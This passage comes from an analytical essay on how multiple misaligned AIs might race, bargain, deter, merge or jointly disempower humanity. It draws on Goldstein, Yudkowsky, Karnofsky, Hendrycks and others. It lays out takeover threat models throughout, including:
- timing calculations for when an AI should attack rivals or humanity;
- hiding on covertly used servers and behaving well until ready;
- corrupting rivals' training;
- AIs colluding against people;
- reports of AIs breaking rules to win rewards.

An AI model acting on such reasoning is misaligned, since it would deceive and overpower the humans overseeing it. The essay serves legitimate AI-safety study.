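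The second AI might attack instead. Its attack would be ready on day LT + TT + AT and the first AI's defence on day TT + DT, so it would win only if

LT + AT < DT

or if the first AI had not bothered to defend itself. With a lag of 60 days, the first AI's defence would have to take more than two months for this to work. The second AI would also risk having no defence when the first AI struck. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the follower will rarely attack.

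They also think the leader will rarely defend, because a failed attack would leave it in roughly the same position as a successful defence, facing a hostile equal. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two clash only once. If the first AI spent a month on a failed attack, it would have no defence, while its rival would have one and could start preparing an attack. A leader that expected a second clash would have much more reason to protect itself first.

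### Not knowing who is first

Uncertainty about who is first makes attacking less attractive and defending more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent this uncertainty by letting the lag be negative. An AI that is sure the gap is six months but only 50% sure that it is ahead assigns 50% probability to a lag of plus six months and 50% to a lag of minus six months.

The case for defence is weaker than it looks when both AIs would take the same time to attack and the same time to defend. An AI that is ahead can win if AT < LT + DT, and an AI that is behind can defend itself in time only if LT + DT < AT. Exactly one of these is true, so if the leader's attack would work, the follower's defence would come too late. In that case, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind cannot save itself by defending. Not knowing its position gives an AI a reason to defend only if it is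 also unsure about the times, or doubts that a leader would attack.

Suppose that victory is worth 1 to an AI, living alongside its rival 0.5, a failed attack 0.2 and being disabled 0. Suppose too that the AI that is ahead will attack and the one behind will defend. The table shows how sure the AI must be that a leader's attack would beat a follower's defence for attacking to be its better choice.

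| The AI's confidence that it is first | It attacks if it thinks a leader's attack has at least this chance of working |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 20% | 82% |

The threshold rises considerably, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect. But if the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6 days, a leader's attack is almost certain to work, so an AI that expects a leader to attack does better by attacking even if it is only 20% confident of being first. If it expected a leader to leave it alone, it would attack only if it was more than 37.5% sure of being first. Uncertainty about who is first therefore prevents attacks mainly when the race could be close or when the AIs don't expect a leader to attack.

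Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also propose giving each AI less information about its opponents, so that it is less confident of winning. Political scientists usually argue instead that rivals who know each other's strength are less likely to fight. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether rivals can keep to an agreement. Information helps them agree on a division that reflects their strength, but if they could not keep to it, the information would mostly help the stronger one decide when to strike.

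### More rivals

Extra rivals also cost the leader time in the model, because it must divide its effort among them if they differ.

Suppose the leader needs 6 days to prepare an attack on each rival and wants to launch them all at once. The nearest rival is 10 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, so it will be safe on day 13. With two rivals, the leader is ready on day 12 and wins, but with three it isn't ready until day 18, which is too late.

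If the rivals are 10, 20 and 30 days behind, the leader could instead attack them one at a time, on days 6, 12 and 18, and catch each before it was ready. This would work only if the first attack did not alert the others, or if they could not speed up their defences once alerted. So a leader facing many rivals might have to give up the surprise of attacking them all at once to use the extra time it has against those further behind.

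Each rival is also a possible attacker, which makes a defence more valuable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that one finished defence protects an AI from every other AI, so in their model extra rivals increase the resources needed to attack but not to defend. If each attacker required a different defence, the advantage of defending would shrink. They also note that a leader might disable only its two or three closest rivals, so it could leave very few AIs even without winning outright.

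More projects would probably also shorten the lags, by filling in the gaps between levels of capability. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend simply building more AIs. Having more AIs would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous ones, or to detect and disable those that already exist.

### The pressure to strike early

The model includes only AIs that are already racing, but an AI might worry more about those that do not exist yet. If almost every misaligned AI has open-ended goals that conflict with everyone else's, only one would survive. Each new AI would make any particular one less likely to win, so an AI too weak to win today could not wait indefinitely.

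Waiting can improve an AI's chance of overpowering humanity, but it also gives rivals time to appear. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity now, and that this chance doubles every year. The number of competing AIs, starting with this one alone, grows by half every year, and once humanity is defeated, each AI is equally likely to beat the others. The AI's overall chance of winning is then its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. This rises from 1% to about 7% after nearly seven years, when victory over humanity becomes certain, and then falls by a third every year. In this example, the AI's best time to strike is as soon as that victory is certain.

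If instead the number of AIs doubles every year and an AI's chance of beating humanity grows only by half, waiting a year lowers its overall chance of winning from 1% to 0.75%. Its best choice is then to attack today, though it will almost certainly fail. On this reasoning, the slower an AI improves, the more likely it is to attack while badly prepared.

New versions shorten the time an AI has. A company that plans to replace its AI in three months may give the new version slightly different goals. If the current AI cares only about its own goals, the new version is as much a rival as a competitor's AI would be. The current AI then has only until its replacement is released to act, which may be far less time than it needs to prepare.

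An AI might also try to slow its rivals. It could sabotage other developers, or arrange for a different AI to cause a disaster alarming enough that governments slow everybody down. If it did this soon enough, it would not need to act right away.

This is compatible with the conclusion that more rivals favour defence, because that conclusion is about rivals that already exist, which give an AI a reason to protect itself. Rivals the AI expects later make waiting less valuable, and a defence helps against them only if it will still work against something more advanced.

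The argument for attacking early assumes that losing to a future rival is no better than failing now. An AI with modest goals would have more to lose from a hopeless attack, and so would one that expected later AIs to bargain with it. The AI would also have to foresee its rivals but be too weak to deal with them in a better way. But if some AIs did reason this way, we would probably see clumsy attacks before a competent one. Those would warn people, and a leading AI planning a surprise attack would face governments that were already watching for one.

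### How long are the lags now?

In the history of weapons and space travel, Bostrom found gaps of 1 to 60 months between the first to develop a technology and the next. Yudkowsky guessed that five more actors would become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If they were evenly spaced, the nearest would be about five months behind. The most obvious current evidence is that leading AI companies often release models of similar ability within weeks or months of each other.

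Those intervals are a weak guide to the lag in the model because release dates depend on safety testing, marketing and chip supply as well as technical progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If another company had finished an equally good model in May 2023 and released it in June, the releases would have been three months apart, but the real gap would have been nine months. A company could also match the leader but keep its best model private. An AI that its makers use only for research might begin its takeoff without being released.

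Test scores can also misrepresent how far one developer is ahead of another. A model may lead a ranking by a few points without being months ahead in the abilities that matter for attack or defence, and a test on which every model scores nearly full marks cannot show a lead. Models that anyone can download show how far behind people without their own laboratory would be, but they are weak evidence of the gap between two companies at the frontier.

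Theft can erase a lead that took years to build. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed the American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Moscow. A stolen AI model would be more useful than a stolen design, because the thief could run it immediately.

Faster research may be the most important complication. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (short for "decisive strategic advantage") corrects its writer's earlier argument about a soft takeoff, in which AI changes the world like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The earlier argument was that a 30-year lead was probably enough to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution, so at that speed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Such leads are fairly common, so somebody might well gain a decisive advantage.

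The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year, so it is one year behind. If research becomes ten times faster and the leader still has only 100 private ideas, the rival is about five weeks behind. The essay compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90% of a project's new ideas are public, most of the acceleration comes from something that helps both projects, like a wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

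A leader can resist this by keeping more of its discoveries private, attracting the best researchers or lobbying for rules that slow its competitors. But if secrecy keeps a company from selling anything, it may run out of money and fall behind. One reader of the essay suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make it easier to keep ideas secret. The essay's writer agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. The writer also guessed that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

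The effect of a shorter lag depends on whether attacks speed up too. Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The first AI wins comfortably. If research becomes ten times faster and all three times shrink tenfold, the first AI still wins. But an attack that depends on building robots or growing viruses may still take 30 days while the lag falls to 6 and the defence stays at 3. The second AI is then safe after 9 days, 21 days before the attack is ready.

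A quick victory is therefore most plausible if the first AI can stop its rival by thinking and hacking alone, for example by corrupting the rival's training. If the first AI needs new weapons or factories, a lag of a few weeks is probably too short, unless it first lengthens the lag, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

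## What happens if several superintelligences survive side by side?

If a second AI gets its defence ready in time, the first does not gain sole control, at least for a while. The timing model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein stops there because it covers only one clash between the two AIs, but in reality they would have to coexist afterwards. They could divide the world's territory or resources, or leave each other alone because attacking would lose them more than they gained. They could also fight a war that neither can win. If many AIs survived, they might compete in a crowded economy. The AIs could also merge into one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Merging would produce a singleton directly, and each of the other arrangements could still turn into one later.

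### Why rivals often prefer a deal

In James Fearon's bargaining model of war, which Goldstein applies to AI, both sides have a reason not to fight. Suppose A and B both want a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

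In general, if A's chance of winning is p and war costs the two sides a and b, a share x for A beats war for both when

p − a < x < p + b

The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the total that a war would waste, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

A deal can leave the weaker side with nothing. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, B would expect a net loss of 0.05 from fighting and would do better to hand over everything. A could then become a singleton without a war. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power for a related reason: the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. A deal that leaves two superintelligences in place therefore requires the weaker one to be able to win sometimes or do serious damage.

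### What can destroy the bargaining range

The range of splits both sides would accept disappears if they disagree too much about who would win. A will not accept less than it expects to get from war, and B will not give up more than it expects to lose. If A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake, no split satisfies both.

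| Estimates of A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| A says 65%, B says 55% | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| A says 75%, B says 45% | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | No |
| A says 65%, B says 55% | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.57 | No |

In the last row, a small disagreement about the odds is enough to start a war because fighting wastes little. That might be true of two AIs that fought mainly by hacking each other, so they would have to agree closely about their chances of winning to avoid a fight.

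Goldstein expects AI and humanity to disagree about who would win a war, partly because test scores do not translate into chances of victory and the two have never fought. Both difficulties would apply to a pair of new superintelligences. They might be better than governments at comparing evidence, but an AI that revealed a secret weapon to prove its strength could lose the weapon. A war that starts only because of such a disagreement should be fairly short, since both sides learn from the fighting who is stronger.

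Shifts in power are a harder problem, because they can lead to war even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose the resources produce 1 unit a year for ten years, and each side in a war loses an amount equal to a tenth of the remaining output. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but a breakthrough will raise this to 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units. If B waits, A can take everything from the second year onwards, because B would then expect 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 = 0 units from fighting. The most A can credibly offer is all of the first year's output, 1 unit. A could promise more later, but nothing would make it keep the promise, so B attacks today.

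The outcome would be different if A's chance of winning rose by only three percentage points a year. B would then lose about 0.57 units by waiting a year, and A could compensate B out of that year's output. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon found that rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts smoothly. The danger comes from sudden jumps in power, which could happen because AI systems sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was one attempt to prevent such a jump.

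Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where the high ground gave a military advantage to whoever held it, so no compromise over it could last. Similarly, if B gave up a tenth of its computing chips to keep the peace, A would be stronger and could demand more. Goldstein makes a similar point about an AI's right to improve itself, since even limited permission allows a limited shift in power.

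Finally, a range of deals that both sides prefer to war can be useless if nobody can enforce the deal they choose. A and B might agree to draw lots instead of fighting, with a 60% chance that A gets everything. But if B won the draw, A could attack anyway. B would get the resources only if it won both the draw and the war, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. B would have a 40% chance if it fought at the start.

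### Dividing the world, or fighting over it

A division of territory is more likely to last than most promises because each side can defend its own share. It is stable if taking territory requires more resources than holding it, and distance would help a great deal. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that war across interstellar distances mostly favours the defender, so an AI with a few million years to establish itself in a distant galaxy would be almost impossible to dislodge. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, he calls a future with one ruling AI "AI monotheism" and one with many competing AIs "AI polytheism".

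The start of space colonisation could give an AI a second chance at supremacy. An AI that could not destroy its rivals on Earth might still cut off most of their energy and keep them from launching self-replicating probes. If it kept this up for long enough, it would own nearly everything within reach. If no AI managed this, the AIs might settle regions too far apart to affect one another, and each could then be a singleton in its own region by Bostrom's definition.

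Dividing the Earth would be much harder. Rival AIs would share power grids and communications networks, and would depend on a small number of factories for advanced chips. None could safely leave those factories entirely to a rival. They could run the factories jointly, but this would require the trust that dividing territory is supposed to make unnecessary.

If division failed, the AIs might still limit their war. Goldstein illustrates this choice with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is the better choice for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to choose it too, and total war is better if that likelihood is below 50%.

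People have often kept conflicts limited by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to notice, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that AI and humanity would share few such limits, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or borders. Two AIs would probably share more. If both learned from human writing, they would know the same historical limits, and they might see similar technical ones, such as leaving each other's original data centres alone.

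A war could go on indefinitely only in the unusual case where both sides could replace their losses and could not make a deal that held. The most plausible cause is a commitment problem that fighting does not solve, for example if each side expects the other to use any truce to develop a decisive weapon. A lasting war might consist mostly of sabotage and theft, with both sides avoiding damage to things they hope to own. But even a balanced war is unlikely to be permanent, because one lucky discovery could end it, and the longer it lasted, the more each side would gain from finding a way to enforce peace.

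### Deterrence and the fear of a monopoly

Two sides can avoid war without trust or an agreed border if each can make an attack, or a bid for supremacy, not worth attempting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states are already close to this position, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished, because they could be destroyed if the state succeeded or if it lost control of its AI.

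The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to secretly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power and cooling systems, then fire missiles at the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily avoid this by building underground, since construction could take three to five times as long and hackers and insiders could still sabotage the site.

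Under nuclear deterrence, an attacker risks the destruction of its own cities, but under MAIM, a state that races for superintelligence and suffers sabotage may lose little more than an expensive project. Suppose that a state values a monopoly at 1, not racing at 0, and losing the project at -0.2. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the punishment were a nuclear war, which the state valued at -20, a 5% chance would be enough to deter it. MAIM therefore needs either sabotage that is very likely to succeed or a believable threat to go far beyond sabotage.

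To maintain the regime, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states spell out the steps of escalation so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They want data centres far from cities, inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and controls to keep advanced chips away from reckless governments. They also suggest agreements against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their defences against ballistic missiles.

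Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI projects. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless. These doubts weaken the deterrent, because a state that does not expect an attack has less reason to hold back.

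But the same governments might take enormous risks if they became convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think this is most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. MAIM might therefore fail to deter a project in its early years and then provoke a war near the end, when the project was impossible to ignore.

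Fear of a first strike can lead to one even if neither side wants a monopoly. Suppose coexistence is worth 0.5 to each of two states, striking first is worth 0.45, and being the target of a first strike is worth 0.1. Both prefer peace. But if a state thinks there is a probability q that the other is about to strike, waiting is worth only 0.5 − 0.4q, so striking is better when q is above 12.5%. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to strike, and a false rumour could start a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* places these first-strike instabilities before the stage at which a single powerful AI could shape the world, so humanity would have to survive them before a singleton could emerge.

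AI makes such suspicions hard to settle. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. They add that AI could also help, for example by monitoring arms control agreements and making binding commitments possible.

A world with evenly matched rivals is not necessarily safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. When the states are almost level and fear catastrophe less than the danger of losing, the only stable outcome is for both to race, even though each knows the risk. If they fear catastrophe more, a mutual pause also becomes stable, but each will pause only if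 it trusts the other to do so. If they fear it more still, pausing is the best choice for each, whether or not it trusts the other.

Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is possible in a wider range of cases when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. The preprint's 15% figure comes from surveys of experts, and the model allows only two states and two levels of caution, so its boundaries are only illustrative. The qualitative result is still plausible, and it gives reason to doubt that a close race by itself produces a stable balance.

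Two superintelligences might deter each other more reliably than two governments. Each could hide copies of itself in many places, and if a first strike missed a few, the surviving copies could retaliate. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines for the same reason. The balance would last only while neither AI could find all of the other's copies at once, and both would keep searching for a way to do so.

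### Can a crowd of AIs last?

The AI researcher Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI has to consist of rival agents. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which developers would automate AI research piece by piece. Some systems would propose designs, others would prepare data and others would run tests, and each would stop after completing its limited task. Drexler argued that together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including improve themselves as a group, without any of them having plans for the whole world.

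Drexler's proposal illustrates that a very capable economy need not contain an agent trying to take control. But people might not keep it that way. Customers will often prefer one system that handles a whole project to a set of tools they must direct themselves, and somebody could assemble the tools into an agent. The systems might also go beyond their limited tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, in pursuit of the rewards that developers use to train them.

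Millidge argues that power could stay divided among several AIs even if they have ambitions. An aspiring singleton would have to double its abilities in much less time than its lead over its rivals. But training a new model currently takes perhaps three to six months, and adding chips and electricity takes months or years. He also thinks the evidence so far weakly suggests diminishing returns, since each equal improvement in a language model takes a multiple of the previous resources. A leader a few months ahead would then complete only one or two rounds of improvement before the others caught up. He allows that an AI might learn to improve without retraining, which would be much faster.

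If no AI wins early, he expects coalitions to stop any of them from winning later. He compares the situation to strategy games in which each player builds an empire. A strong human player usually beats the computer's empires by growing a little faster and using each gain to grow faster still. The same strategy tends to fail against other people, because they notice and join forces. After alliances shift many times, the game often settles into two blocs of nearly equal strength.

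Weaker AIs could stop a stronger one by joining forces, but only if they do so before it outgrows all of them combined. Suppose the leading AI has 30 units of strength and ten rivals have 7 each. The leader can beat any one of them, but together they have 70. If the leader grows by 50% a year and the rivals by 30%, it overtakes all ten combined in just under six years. If those growth rates were monthly instead, the rivals would have less than six months to form a coalition.

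The coalition would also have to hold together. Each rival would prefer the others to do the fighting. If only five of the ten joined, they would have 35 units against 30, and the leader could gain the advantage by bribing one of them to change sides. States face the same difficulty. Together, the second- to tenth-strongest countries could probably defeat the strongest, but they seldom try. Millidge's strategy games may exaggerate how easily coalitions form, since the players communicate instantly and care about little except winning.

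Growing large may also cause fewer problems for AIs than for human organizations. Companies and empires become hard to run as they grow, because their members pursue their own interests and pass on information badly. Identical AI copies might share goals and exchange data directly and very quickly. If so, the limits that keep one firm from absorbing an economy would be much weaker. The copies might not stay loyal, but even a small advantage from scale would be enough to concentrate power over time.

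The number of AIs in a crowded economy could also stay stable while competition changed their values by selecting for growth. Bostrom thought only a singleton could stop that selection. If the AIs found an easy way to combine, their number might change too.

### Merger into one agent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, proposed such a way in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list for people interested in superintelligence. The post starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but must keep paying to make sure that managers and staff serve the new company's interests.

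Two AIs might escape the permanent burden by building a third AI and transferring all their information and property to it. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, the scores by which each ranks possible outcomes. Each of the original AIs would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

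Yudkowsky expects something similar. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the AIs would ideally read one another's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect to get otherwise, and then adopt a shared utility function that reflects the agreement. In the earlier example, A would accept any merged goal worth at least 0.5 to it, and B any worth at least 0.3. The merger would also prevent broken promises, since A and B would no longer exist as separate agents.

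When two AIs merge by giving each of their goals a weight, the new AI may not divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants digits of pi, and they give A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If a unit of resources makes 10 paperclips or 20 digits, it adds 6 to the merged score when used for paperclips and 8 when used for digits. The new AI would use everything for digits, even though A's goal has the larger weight. The two would do better to write a division of resources into the new goal, for instance by requiring that 60% always go to paperclips.

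Verification is the harder problem. Dai thinks that checking a new AI is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because both parties can monitor the site where the new one is built. They could hand over their resources to it in small instalments, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any one stage. But the last step requires both old AIs to shut down. An AI can copy itself almost anywhere, and one hidden copy with some chips could restart the rivalry. The stronger party might also build a flaw into the new AI that was too subtle for the weaker one to find.

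Today's AI systems would face a further obstacle to merging, because their goals, if they have any, are encoded in billions or trillions of learned numbers that nobody can read reliably. Two such systems could still jointly train a successor on examples that reflected a compromise, but neither would know for certain what the successor wanted. Merger is currently a proposal about hypothetical AIs. Future systems may understand their own workings far better, and those that did could gain from merging while others could not.

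Dai also thought the process might stop with two groups left. Minds that could not merge might instead each rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that all of them had done so. Once only two groups were left, there would be no third party, and if the two could not verify each other directly, they might stay separate. Their best remaining options would then be to divide territory or deter each other.

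*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, has a "race" ending in which two rival AIs merge. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps developing its AI despite evidence that it is misaligned. The Chinese project DeepCent has a weaker AI that is also misaligned. The two governments arm themselves on their AIs' advice and come close to war before they sign a treaty. Its main provision is that both sides will replace their AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, that the two AIs design together. People think Consensus-1 will keep the peace, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. It later kills humanity with biological weapons.

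Consensus-1, the AI in the ending of *AI 2027*, appears to meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Once it has replaced the older systems, nobody can challenge it, and it controls both countries' industry and weapons. Chapter 11 of his *Superintelligence* considers how a world with several powers might unify by treaty after the transition to machine intelligence, and Consensus-1 is an extreme case of this. Under a more limited treaty, two AIs could keep their separate territories and create a joint enforcer with authority over only a few matters, such as weapons. The enforcer would also be a singleton if it could overpower its founders, but if either founder could withdraw and rearm, the arrangement would be only an alliance.

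A close race might still end in a singleton, because the AIs could merge. If two AIs of similar strength are only a few days apart, conquest might be impossible, but they might still have good reason to combine. The commitment problems Goldstein describes are as much a reason to merge as to fight, because rivals that cannot trust each other's promises have the most to gain from becoming a single agent that needs no promises. How often they would merge depends mainly on whether verification is feasible, which nobody knows yet.

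A merged AI would give weight only to the goals of those who had something to bargain with. In the story, the governments believe they are the parties to the treaty, but the AIs negotiate it. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligences able to build systems they all trust will form a coalition without humans in it, whether or not they ever become a single agent.

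## Can AI systems disempower humanity without a single agent in control?

Humanity might lose control of its future even if no singleton forms, because separate AIs could make agreements that leave people out. How likely this is depends partly on which kind of power people would lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds that people often confuse when arguing about AI takeover.

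### Power over people and power to act

An agent has power over people if it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Such power can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power over people domination when it is illegitimate.

Power to act is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales is mostly interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. He calls the loss of this capacity incapacitation. He uses a third term, disenfranchisement, for when humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. Of the three, this is closest to what writers on AI usually mean by disempowerment, which is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its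 own future.

People could suffer one of these losses without the others. If AIs fed and entertained everyone and made every important decision, people might live well but have no say in their future. Bales describes a larger version, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

Bales uses these terms to find a gap in a simple argument that AIs will gain power and, because one party's gain is always another's loss, humans will lose it. The usual reasons for expecting AIs to seek money, technology and resources concern their power to act. One agent can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher grows rich by curing cancer and the patients recover, whereas domination necessarily takes power away from somebody.

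Even without a single agent in control, AIs might disempower humanity for two reasons. First, they might seek power over people in order to use our labour or to stop us from switching them off. This reason applies only if they are strong enough to control us but still weak enough to need our work or fear our resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force must also serve them better than trade, and force is risky if people can retaliate or find allies among other AIs. Second, AIs might take the land, energy and materials that people live on, even if people were useless and harmless to them. Their goals would have to be enormous in scope, though, and Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

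Neither argument requires the AIs to be one agent. Bales points out that many AIs with modest goals might together deprive people of what they need, just as locusts strip a field even though each one eats little.

### Many AIs against humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. On his figures, training this AI takes about 10^30 calculations, while running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware.

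These figures are guesses. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be only about 3 million copies at first, closer to the size of a very large company than to that of a rival civilisation. Karnofsky's argument could still hold, because the population would keep growing as long as each copy earned more than it cost.

The AIs would need somewhere to run that people could not shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while making it look as if the servers were doing ordinary work. Most would behave well until they were ready. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless attacks on its government before a revolution, until it sees a chance to rise together.

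People often object that if many companies and governments have AIs, the AIs will balance one another. Karnofsky answers that this balance doesn't help us if the AIs are willing to cooperate against humans, because then all that matters is the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. He assumes the AIs are willing, to see what would follow. Copies of one model might be, but AIs from rival companies with different goals would need a reason to work together.

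In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally come to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He reasons that humans could not join deals that depend on checking a superintelligence's code, because they cannot reason reliably about that code. Even two AIs that wanted completely different futures could both prefer to kill everyone and toss a coin for the universe rather than give people time to switch them both off.

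However, an AI could also gain by siding with humans against another AI. Suppose two AIs working together would defeat humanity 95% of the time and then split everything equally, so each expects 47.5% of the total. If people wanted only a tenth, they could offer one of the AIs the other nine tenths. It would do better to accept if, with human help, it had more than about a 53% chance of beating its rival. People who still ran the power stations and chip factories might well be able to give it that advantage, but once AIs ran them, human help would be worth very little. The AI would also have to believe that we would keep the agreement, and we would have to trust it not to attack us afterwards.

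A slow takeoff might improve our position, because AIs would spend years working under human laws and might come to rely on them. But laws protect weaker groups only while stronger ones have a reason to keep them. AIs able to remove us could agree on new rules among themselves, and several of them would then rule instead of one.

### Enough power to destroy, not enough to rule

An AI might do enormous harm without being able to take over. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of his book chapter, Kaj Sotala (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. This is a lower bar than a decisive strategic advantage.

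Sotala also thinks that an AI might turn against its developers to act more freely or to protect itself against a takeover by a stronger AI, rather than to control the world. It could therefore attack much earlier than an AI that was waiting until it could take over. Sotala worries, for instance, about an AI that acts too soon and carries out a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people.

More AIs mean more chances of a catastrophe. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 5% chance of causing one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. A world with many rival AIs may therefore be less likely to end up under one ruler but more likely to suffer a catastrophe.

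Still, a catastrophe need not disempower humanity. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europeans, and the survivors rebuilt their societies and went on governing themselves. An attack by an AI without the means to rule would leave humanity permanently powerless if it killed everyone. It might also do so indirectly, if another AI exploited the disorder or if desperate governments handed over control in order to recover. The possibility of such an attack is a good reason to think that extinction doesn't require a singleton, but a weaker reason to think that survivors would lose control of their future.

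### Competition that nobody steers

Humanity could also lose control without any AI attacking. In a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano imagined people using AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as sales or reported crime. In his scenario, the measures slowly become worse indicators of what people care about, and institutions that depend on them become harder to correct.

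In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a hypothetical "production web". Companies automate their management one after another because it helps them compete, and they come to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argues that removing any one company would not help, because another would take its place.

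*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the same pressure on firms and governments. A firm that keeps strict human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that lets AIs decide. A state that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind one that gives AIs more authority.

Over time, a modest difference in growth would be enough to shift most of an economy away from firms that keep people in charge, even if each firm's AI did what its owner asked. Suppose that half of an economy belongs to firms that keep people in charge, which grow by 5% a year, and half to firms that don't, which grow by 10%. The first group's share falls from 50% to about 20% after thirty years and about 6% after sixty.

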